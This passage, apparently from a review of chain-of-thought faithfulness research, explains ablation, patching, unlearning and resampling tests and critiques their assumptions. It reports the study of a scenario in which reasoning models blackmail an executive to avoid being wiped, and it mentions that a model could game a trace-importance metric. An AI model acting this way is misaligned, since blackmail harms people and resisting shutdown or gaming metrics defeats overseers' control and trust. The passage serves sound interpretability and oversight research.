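The filler test replaces the whole trace with a row of "..." tokens. This gives the model extra tokens to compute over but no written packs, prices or totals. If the model answers more accurately with the dots than with an empty trace, some of the benefit of a trace may come from computation that the text doesn't show.

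Lanham and colleagues summarise the truncation and mistake tests with the area over a curve. For truncation, the curve shows the share of answers that match the full-trace answer at each cut, and the area above it is close to 0 if the answer is settled from the start. For example, if four-step traces have match rates of 40% with no steps, 50% after S1, 90% after both S2 and S3, and 100% after S4, joining these points with straight lines gives an area above the curve of 0.25.

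| Question set | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on the three school-science sets. These changes didn't always improve accuracy. The trace lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, and on LogiQA it affected answers considerably but raised accuracy by only one point.

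Paraphrasing the traces left accuracy almost unchanged, and filler didn't raise it on any question set. So neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation alone seems to explain why traces helped this model.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, traces made less difference for larger models and for easier sums. The trend seems to have continued. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing detailed intermediate steps. If so, a newer model is less likely to need its trace to reach its answer.

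### From question sets to single traces

Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way traces could be unfaithful, and reported rates over whole question sets. They had no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with their results.

Later researchers used similar tests to judge individual traces. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces everything after a given step with filler and counts the reasoning after that step as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Zaman and Srivastava applied a similar rule in their "..." test on traces that didn't mention a hint. They used a single "..." because non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements.

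These later versions use filler for a different purpose. Lanham and colleagues checked whether dots improve accuracy over having no trace, which would be a bad sign for faithfulness. In the later versions, a changed answer is a good sign. The same model can pass both tests or fail both, so a "filler result" means little unless the researcher specifies the comparison.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that removing or altering steps does not directly determine whether a specific trace is faithful. These interventions can still show that a certain kind of trace tends to affect answers.

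### If the answer doesn't change

The verdict on a single step usually depends on an argument like this:

1. The researchers changed the step.
2. The model's answer did not change.
3. If the model had used the step, changing it would have changed the answer.
4. Therefore the model did not use the step.

Premise 1 can be true of the text but false of the information in it. Paraphrasing S2 as "The packs cost sixteen dollars" changes every word but keeps all the information S4 depends on. A paraphrase test does this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident when a model is supposed to insert a mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have introduced one.

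Premise 2 depends on how finely the researchers measure the answer. A model that becomes much less confident in $4 may still answer $4. Multiple-choice questions can also hide a change. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the original trace led to 7.2%, and a trace with an inserted mistake led to 6%, which was not among the options, so the model chose 4.67%. If it had chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the mistake.

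Premise 3 is the weakest, and it can fail in at least three ways.

The model may recompute the missing result. Suppose it normally uses the 16 from S2 when it writes S4. If researchers delete S2, it can multiply four packs by $4 in its activations and still subtract 16. The model can therefore write S4 without S2, even though it used S2 in the original run.

Deleting a step may not change the answer if another step contains the same result. Suppose S3 instead read "Check: four packs at $4 cost $16." The 16 would then be in both S2 and S3, so deleting either one leaves it in the other. Tested one at a time, both steps appear to have no effect, even if deleting them together would make the model's answer wrong. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a trace of n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of steps to delete. That is 15 for the pens trace and far too many to test for a trace with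 hundreds of steps, so some researchers use gradients to choose which steps to remove.

A later step may also correct the error. After "4 × $4 = $18", the model may write "No, that is $16" and continue. The answer then remains $4 because the model responded to the altered step, so the unchanged answer is not good evidence that the model ignored it.

In each of these cases, changing the step has little or no effect on the answer, and the test measures that correctly. Researchers go wrong only when they infer that the model didn't use the step in the original run, because a model can use a step it doesn't need.

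### A reasoning model that works around edits

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a reasoning model works around altered steps. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 256 three-digit addition problems with traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

One experiment changed a digit in one reasoning step, such as changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and recorded the next number the model wrote. A model that relies on the text should write 641, while one that relies on something else may write 541. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the edited number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

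Kang and colleagues conclude that, in at least half of those copying cases, the model had determined its answer independently of the trace. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the earlier sums were still in the text. The model could have recovered 546 from 541 + 5, and it would then also have been using the trace.

They then let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the error, usually with something like "Wait". In 8, it gave the correct answer without correcting the wrong steps before it. In 6, it added a step that made the wrong number fit, such as turning an edited 252 + 500 into 252 + 500 − 325. In the other 2, it followed the error to a wrong answer. An LLM judge labelled 3,072 continuations and also found explicit correction most common, at 66.6%, but it put following the error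 at 11.7%.

If researchers looked only at the final answer, nearly all these traces would appear to have no effect on the model. Kang and colleagues consider the final answer a poor measure because most of the continuations openly respond to the edited step. They also warn that the corrections don't prove the reasoning is faithful. The model may already have the correct answer in its activations and write a correction because the edited number doesn't lead to it.

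Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit itself changes how the model works by controlling the model's attention. They recorded attention weights on 20 unedited problems and forced the model to use them while it processed edited traces. For the step where the model adds the tens, this raised the share of edits it followed from 21.1% to 73.3%. When they used attention weights recorded on edited problems instead, the share was only 14.7%, so forcing the weights was not enough to cause the increase.

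The model therefore seems to move its attention away from a number that looks wrong, so it may rely on the same step much more in an untouched trace than an ordinary edit test suggests. But forced attention is also unnatural, so 73.3% is not an estimate of normal reliance. Premise 3 clearly fails here, although the effect was weaker for most other steps and the model may be able to do three-digit addition without a trace.

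### If the answer does change

Conversely, when the answer changes after an edit, researchers also infer that the model must have used the original step. This inference fails if the edited text affects the model in a way the original text did not.

Suppose the recalling model is given "4 × $4 = purple" in place of S2 and then answers $5. It never relied on the total in S2, but the strange text disrupted its recall. A more natural mistake can also change the answer. A model that has already recalled the answer may not use a correct total of $16, but may still follow a wrong total of $18 because the text now contradicts its memory.

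Filler carries the same risk. Lanham and colleagues found that long rows of dots slightly reduced accuracy on two of their question sets, and they suggest this happened because the model had seen little such text in training. A rule that counts every changed answer as evidence of faithfulness would also count changes caused by unfamiliar text.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making edits look more like ordinary model text, or by having the model generate a different step and continue from it. But the model may easily correct a mistake that is too natural, in which case the answer stays the same for the reasons above.

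### Measuring the loss of confidence

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measure how far confidence in the correct answer falls when a step is wrong. They call this measure Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the software converts the scores into probabilities.

They alter step k, delete all the later steps and compare the model's next-token logits with those after the full, correct trace. They reject edits that change the length by more than two tokens or that the model finds much less probable than the original. The calculation is:

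- LD = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other answer) / S
- NLDD = 100 × (LD after the original trace − LD after the altered trace) / |LD after the original trace|

S is the typical spread of the model's logits, averaged over correct traces. Suppose the margin in favour of "4" is 4 units after the original pens trace and 1 unit after "4 × $4 = $18". NLDD is then 75. If the margin instead grew to 5 units, NLDD would be −25.

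Ye and colleagues divide by S to compare models whose logits have different scales, but S appears in every LD and cancels out of NLDD. The models are comparable because NLDD divides by the original margin. This also means that the same absolute fall gives a larger NLDD when the original margin was small.

The study tested three open models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, PrOntoQA logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored above 96. On PrOntoQA, Llama scored 84.3, DeepSeek 20.6 and Gemma-2-9B −52.5, although Gemma answered 99% of the puzzles correctly.

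Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its trace is a rationalisation on which the answer doesn't depend. A score near zero would be better evidence for that, because −52.5 means that changing the trace considerably raised the model's confidence, which is unexpected. Since the edit also deletes the later steps, the increase could come from their absence as well as from the mistake.

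Edits had the largest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, for example at step 5 of 6 in the mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon and report that later steps had little or even negative effect. That drop is plausible for traces that end by restating a result. The peak doesn't establish that the model used step 5 more than step 2. A model that reads a wrong number at step 2 has more correct material elsewhere in the question to recompute from, while an error at step 5 may be the last thing it reads before answering.

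NLDD partly solves the problem with premise 2, since it detects a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. It doesn't solve the problem with premise 3. It also measures only the first token of an answer, so it can miss a change that affects a later one.

### Replacing the activations behind a trace

Researchers can also use patching, which changes the activations a model computes while reading the text rather than the text itself. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, run a model once with a trace and once without. They then repeat the run with the trace, but replace the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from the run without it.

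If the answer becomes less probable, the trace's activations may have been important. But replacing activations anywhere can disrupt a model, so the researchers also patch an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace. Let D be the fall in the log-probability of a fixed reference answer when they patch the trace, and D₀ the fall when they patch the other tokens, with any rise counted as zero. Then:

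- CoT-mediated influence: CMI = max(0, D − D₀) / (D + D₀)
- Bypass score = 1 − CMI

If patching the pens trace lowers the log-probability of "$4" by 3 and patching the other tokens lowers it by 1, CMI is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If both falls are close to zero, a very small number replaces the denominator.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested eight prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. CMI was zero for four of them, including both factual questions, and reached its highest value, 0.564, on a logic problem. They conclude that models often bypass the trace when reaching answers, and call this the dominant pattern.

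Eight prompts are far too few to support that claim for language models in general. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since the text gives a mean CMI of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, but the listed results have a mean of 0.142 and a maximum of 0.564.

A more basic problem with the formula is that CMI is zero whenever D₀ is at least as large as D, however large D is. Patching the pens trace might lower the log-probability of the answer by 3, a substantial fall. If patching random tokens in the question lowers it by 4, CMI is zero and the bypass score is 1. The model needs the question too, so the larger fall doesn't show that it can do without the trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note large control effects for two of the four prompts with a CMI of zero, and treat them as signs of general fragility.

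Averaging over layers can hide an effect as well. One arithmetic problem had an average CMI of only 0.08, but patching particular groups of layers gave the maximum of 1. A low average is therefore weak evidence that the trace had no influence.

### Unlearning what a step contains

Deleting a step from the text doesn't prevent the model from retrieving the same information from its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by changing the weights.

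Their procedure works like this:

1. The model writes a trace, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. Starting from the original model each time, they train it to make one sentence less probable. They target only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model doesn't forget how to write steps at all.
3. They ask the altered model for an answer without a trace.
4. They compare this with the original model's answer without a trace.

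Let y be the original answer and yᵢ the answer after the model has unlearned step i. The trace score is:

- FF-hard = 1 if yᵢ ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

So a trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. A second score gives the importance of each step as the probability the model loses on its original answer:

- FF-soft for step i = p(y) before unlearning − p(y) after unlearning

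In the pens trace, Tutek and colleagues would weaken the model's knowledge of what S2 states, ask it for the change directly and see whether it still answered $4. They avoided problems like this because arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts. Instead, they tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science, sports and general knowledge.

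Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces, depending on the model and question set. Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning changed more answers than a version of the mistake test in 12 of 16 settings. With Llama-3-8B on one science set, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers, while inserting a mistake changed 16.2%. This fits the idea that models often recover a corrupted step from their weights.

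Tutek and colleagues treat FF-hard as a lower bound on faithfulness. If no answer changes, the trace may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have another way to reach the answer. Redundancy therefore remains a problem, even though unlearning makes the information harder to recover.

Some of the changes may also be accidental, which would inflate the score. After unlearning a step, the models typically changed 1% to 5% of their answers to other questions from the same set. If each step has a 4% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step trace has about an 18% chance of at least one such change. FF-hard requires only one change, so it also favours long traces. Having the model unlearn unrelated sentences would show how much of the score comes from accidents.

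Unlike the tests that edit text, this test compares two answers that the model gives without first writing a trace, so it shows whether the content of the trace matches knowledge the model relies on when it answers directly, but not whether the model read and used the written step. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues restrict it to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. This excludes the questions on which the trace changes the answer, where the trace's causal importance is clearest.

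When people rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answers, their ratings correlated only weakly with FF-soft (0.15). A step that looks important to a reader may therefore not be one whose content the model relies on, at least as this test measures it.

### Training and the importance of the trace

Ablation measures can also show how training changes a model's reliance on its traces. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) studied training that rewards only correct final answers.

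Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a graded version of the truncation test. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer after the question and the first k tokens of its trace, and let T be the length of the trace. Then:

- CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. JS is 0 if both distributions give the answer the same probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 if one gives the answer a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. If a model gives $4 the same probability after every token of the pens trace, CIR is 0.

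CIR depends on both how much the trace affects the answer and when. If the first tenth of a trace raises the answer's probability from 0 to 1 and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR can't exceed 0.1, even though the model needed the opening steps. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the model never needed the trace or that the trace has a long, unnecessary ending.

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can recover an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The pens trace should score 1, because the verifier can still subtract $16 from $20. A trace with only "Find the cost and subtract it" would probably score 0, because the verifier would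 need the question to find the numbers.

SR is closer to a measure of coherence than of faithfulness. A trace can score 1 even if some steps are missing or wrong, and that score isn't evidence that the model used the trace.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 logic, algorithm and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, often while accuracy rose. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

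A low CIR is ambiguous, so they also trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write traces was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer directly. Where at least one measure had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. This supports the view that the traces with low scores were unnecessary, at least for most of those tasks.

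Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks with scores close to zero. They first trained the model on example traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then rewarded it for correct answers. The example traces did not include labels for the final answer. The figures below are approximate end-of-training values.

| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
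| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model may have failed to write useful traces at first because it had no examples of them for these problems.

Adding either CIR or SR directly to the reward also generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also calculated a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

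They describe no similar safeguard for CIR. A model can raise its CIR score by keeping the answer uncertain until the end of the trace, whether or not the earlier steps describe how it reached the answer. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness once developers train on CIR.

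## Regenerating the rest of the trace many times

An edited step can look wrong to a model, and the addition experiments of Kang and colleagues suggest that the model then relies on that step less. Researchers can avoid this by letting the model write the replacement. They cut the trace just before a step, have the model continue to a final answer, and repeat this many times. The model samples its tokens at random, so the rollouts differ, and some have something else in place of the original step.

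If we cut the pens trace before S2, most rollouts will probably contain the same calculation, worded differently. A few might start with "$4 / 3 = $1.33 per pen", get a total of $15.96 and answer $4.04. The model generates this alternative itself, so it is a path the model could have taken in the original trace. Comparing rollouts like these with ones that keep S2 shows how much difference S2 made to the answer.

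### Scoring a sentence by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score for each sentence. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH set and chose 10 that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one trace with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

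For each sentence, they did the following:

1. They kept everything before the sentence and sampled 100 rollouts, each of which starts with a replacement sentence.
2. They sampled 100 rollouts that also keep the original sentence. These can serve as the "before" rollouts for the next sentence, so each position needs only one new set of 100.
3. From the rollouts in step 1, they kept only those whose replacement differs in meaning from the original. To judge this, they used a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data.
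4. They compared the final answers in the remaining rollouts with the final answers in the rollouts from step 2.

The filter in step 3 removes rollouts that only reword the sentence, because they give little information about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues call the final score counterfactual importance.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P(a) be the share of rollouts that end in answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) the share with it. Then:

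- D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose that without S2 half the rollouts answer $4 and half answer $4.04, and that with S2 the shares are 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The divergence would be 0 if S2 made no difference to the shares.

The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping them here gives 0.37. A high score can come from either a very helpful sentence or a very harmful one, since a sentence that cut the share of correct answers from 50% to 10% would also score 0.51. However, computing the score doesn't require an answer key.

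### Forced answers

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a method that uses less compute and resembles Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. At each sentence, they stopped the model, added the opening words of a final answer and sampled 100 completions. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

GPT-4o had sorted the sentences by function. Calculations scored highest under forced answering, but under resampling the highest-scoring sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty (a category that includes backtracking). Calculations and recalled facts scored lower under resampling.

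Suppose the pens trace opened with the plan "Find the number of packs, then their price." A model forced to answer right after this plan still has no total to subtract, so its answers are about as bad as they were without it, and the plan looks unimportant. Once S2 supplies the total, 16, the forced answers improve sharply, and S2 gets a high score.

Resampling gives the opposite result. If we cut the trace before S2, the plan is still there, and the model will almost always work out the price of the packs, so S2 scores low. If we cut the trace before the plan, the model may use the price-per-pen route instead and answer $4.04, so the plan scores high.

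In one of the study's traces, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits at four binary digits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The share of resampled rollouts that ended correctly had been falling since sentence 6, but it rose steeply at sentence 13. Forced answering did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

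Forced answering is therefore useful for finding the step that contains a crucial number, because it shows where the answer becomes available in the text. Resampling is usually more useful for finding out why a trace went wrong, because it shows where the trace starts heading toward that answer.

The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. But both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so this result is only modest evidence that the pattern holds in other models, and no evidence that it holds in other subjects.

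The filter could also distort the scores for calculations. A model that compares sentences by general meaning may treat "4 × $4 = $16" and "4 × $4 = $18" as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the rollouts with a wrong total, which are needed to test whether the total matters.

### Effects of one sentence on another

The same rollouts also show how each sentence affects later ones. Bogdan and colleagues measured how often a sentence similar to a given later one appears when an earlier sentence is present, and subtracted how often it appears when the earlier sentence is replaced by a different one. In a trace that compared how often the digits 4 and 8 occur in a book's page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of a later step-by-step recheck by 32 percentage points. A summary of the count of 4s made another check of those 4s 22 points less likely.

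*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling doesn't attribute one unit of a trace to another, but these pairwise scores seem to do that. The paper's other objection, that resampling is not local, is harder to answer. Resampling changes everything after the cut, so the score combines a sentence's direct effect with its indirect effects through the sentences in between. Bogdan and colleagues accept this and measure direct effects with a separate method that blocks attention to a sentence.

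### Easy problems

Resampling can't distinguish between the two models that both write the original pens trace. The recalling model answers $4 whatever it writes, so every step scores zero. The computing model relies on the 16 in S2, but if we remove S2, it works out the price again. The problem is so easy that nearly all its rollouts also end in $4, so every step scores close to zero.

As with deletion, a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the step in the original run. Bogdan and colleagues needed problems that the model solves only some of the time, because answers to other problems don't vary enough to compare. Their results may not hold for problems that a model almost always gets right, which may be most of the problems people give it.

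They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with sentences with several sufficient causes, which is the problem the duplicated 16 caused in the deletion tests.

### Cost and sampling error

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A rollout that starts at a random point in a trace regenerates about half of it on average, so for a trace of n sentences and R rollouts per sentence, the model writes about nR/2 times the length of the original. With 144 sentences and 100 rollouts per sentence, that is 7,200 times the original length, or about 30 million tokens for one trace and roughly 600 million for all 20.

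These figures are best read as an upper bound, because Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts agreeing. Forced answering uses far fewer tokens. If each answer takes ten tokens, 100 answers at each of 144 sentences take 144,000 tokens, about 34 times the length of the original trace.

Even 100 rollouts give a fairly rough estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A single sentence must therefore change the measured accuracy by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In a trace of 144 sentences, around seven would pass that threshold by chance even if none had an effect. To halve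 the error, researchers need four times as many rollouts.

The filter increases the standard error of the difference, to about 17 points if only 10 of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about 10 such rollouts. The problem is worst for calculations, because the model tends to write them again in much the same form.

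Noise also biases KL divergence estimates upward, because they can't be negative and so the errors can't cancel out. With two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect gets an average score of about 0.01. Averages over many sentences of one kind are more reliable than a ranking of the sentences in one trace, but they still contain this bias.

### Ideas that return after removal

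A model may write a removed idea again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same because the idea is still in the trace, and the score for the original sentence is too low. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency under the name resilience.

The resilience score is the number of rounds of resampling that a sentence's idea survives. The trace is first resampled from that sentence, and the new continuation is searched for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is similar enough, the trace is cut there and resampled again. This repeats until nothing similar turns up or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

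They also define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts in which the replaced sentence's idea never comes back. In the pens trace, a rollout that replaces S2 with "Let me think about the price" and then calculates 4 × $4 = $16 would count towards the ordinary score but not the stricter one.

The stricter score also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what the model wrote later. Rollouts that never return to an idea may differ from the others in many ways. For example, a rollout that never mentions the price of the packs has probably gone wrong somewhere else too.

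### Stated reasons for blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the new technology chief plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmails him to survive.

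For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. The ordinary counterfactual score differed little between the kinds of sentence.

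For two evenly split outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. It is also below the 0.01 that noise alone would produce with 100 rollouts on each side. One explanation is that a single outcome already dominated most of these rollouts, so any sentence would have little effect on it. That can't fully explain the result, because the planning sentences scored higher. Their higher score is less surprising than it looks, though, because a trace in which the model never plans blackmail is unlikely to end in it.

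Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role in current models. Removing these sentences leaves the emails about the shutdown in place, and a model could respond to those emails in its activations without writing down a motive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stating the motive makes little difference to what these models do, but much weaker evidence about the motive itself.

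### Sampled and handwritten sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of the new text matters. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might discourage the behavior, such as expressions of doubt or ethical questions. These sentences were written by hand, generated by other models, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they sampled many sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

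The borrowed and handwritten sentences changed the final outcome very little on average. The sampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The text just after the insertion gave a less dramatic picture:

| Scenario | Inserted sentence | Model ignored it | Model changed its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
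| Blackmail | Sampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Sampled | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| MATH problems | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| MATH problems | Sampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On MATH problems, the model ignored sampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, but the sampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The advantage of sampled text may therefore apply only to open-ended decisions, but most editing tests in the literature used questions with a definite answer.

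It's also unclear why sampled sentences work better. The advantage must come from their wording, since a model's activations depend only on the text so far. In the study's examples, a typical handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sampled one is "However, that's speculative", which follows a guess about who might have the passcode. The sampled sentence fits the context better, but it also makes a more specific objection, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

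### Hints and small biases

Resampling can also show where in a trace an unmentioned hint has its effect. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed the first sentence of the trace after the question without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace.

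The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that a trace can omit a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. But the gradual rise doesn't rule out rationalisation, because a model that had already settled on the hinted answer could also write a gradually more persuasive case for it.

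In another experiment, the same researchers used far fewer rollouts per sentence. Qwen3-8B read résumés for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. For each version of a résumé, they collected 500 traces, sampled one rollout from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence, but averaging over hundreds of similar sentences gives a usable estimate. Sentences in which the model reminded itself that it was only deciding whether to interview raised its "yes" rate by 1 to 8 points, depending on the résumé. In one case, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 6 points.

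The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on the final answer, because the earlier text had already determined it. A simple correlation would have been misleading, since traces containing the sentence ended in "no" 99% of the time.

Macar and colleagues think the main limitation of resampling is how much compute it takes, and that it is better suited to analyzing traces afterward than to monitoring a model as it runs. Other researchers have looked for substitutes that need less compute, including probes trained to predict resampling scores.

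### Monte Carlo step values

PRM developers had been resampling traces before this, for a different purpose. They wanted step labels without paying people to write them. Their method estimates a step's value, which is the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point. It is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a probability by random sampling. If researchers sample N rollouts after step t, then:

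- Value of step t = (number of rollouts that end in the correct answer) / N

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular with *Math-Shepherd*. They sampled eight rollouts after each step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Their soft label for a step is the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and their hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

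A step's utility is the value after the step minus the value before it. Suppose the values in the pens trace are 7/8 after S1 and 8/8 after both S2 and S3. S3 then has a perfect value but a utility of zero.

A wrong step can also have a high value. Suppose the model has just written "4 × $4 = $18" and we sample eight rollouts. In seven of them it corrects the total or subtracts 16 anyway, as in the $18 variant, and in one it answers $2. The value is 7/8 and the hard label is 1, although the step is false. Its utility is zero, since the value was already 7/8 after S1. The value is a correct measure of the model's chance of reaching the right answer, but a developer who uses the hard label to judge logical validity will train a PRM to score "4 × $4 = $18" as correct.

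Sampling more rollouts makes the hard label worse in such cases. If the model recovers from an error 20% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery is 59% with four rollouts and 83% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their labels with 160 steps they had labelled by hand. When a 70-billion-parameter model generated the rollouts, hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more.

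The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If a step is correct but the model reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will get a hard label of 0. A step's value therefore depends on which model writes the rollouts, because a stronger model recovers from wrong steps more often and a weaker one fails more often after correct steps.

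Rollout labels cost less than human labels but still use a lot of computation. Eight rollouts after each step of a 13-step solution produce about 52 times as much text as the solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation with a binary search. It tests a wrong solution by running rollouts from the middle. If any rollouts succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise it looks in the first half. A 13-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 13. The search can miss the first error if the model recovers from it in even one rollout.

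### The Qwen comparison

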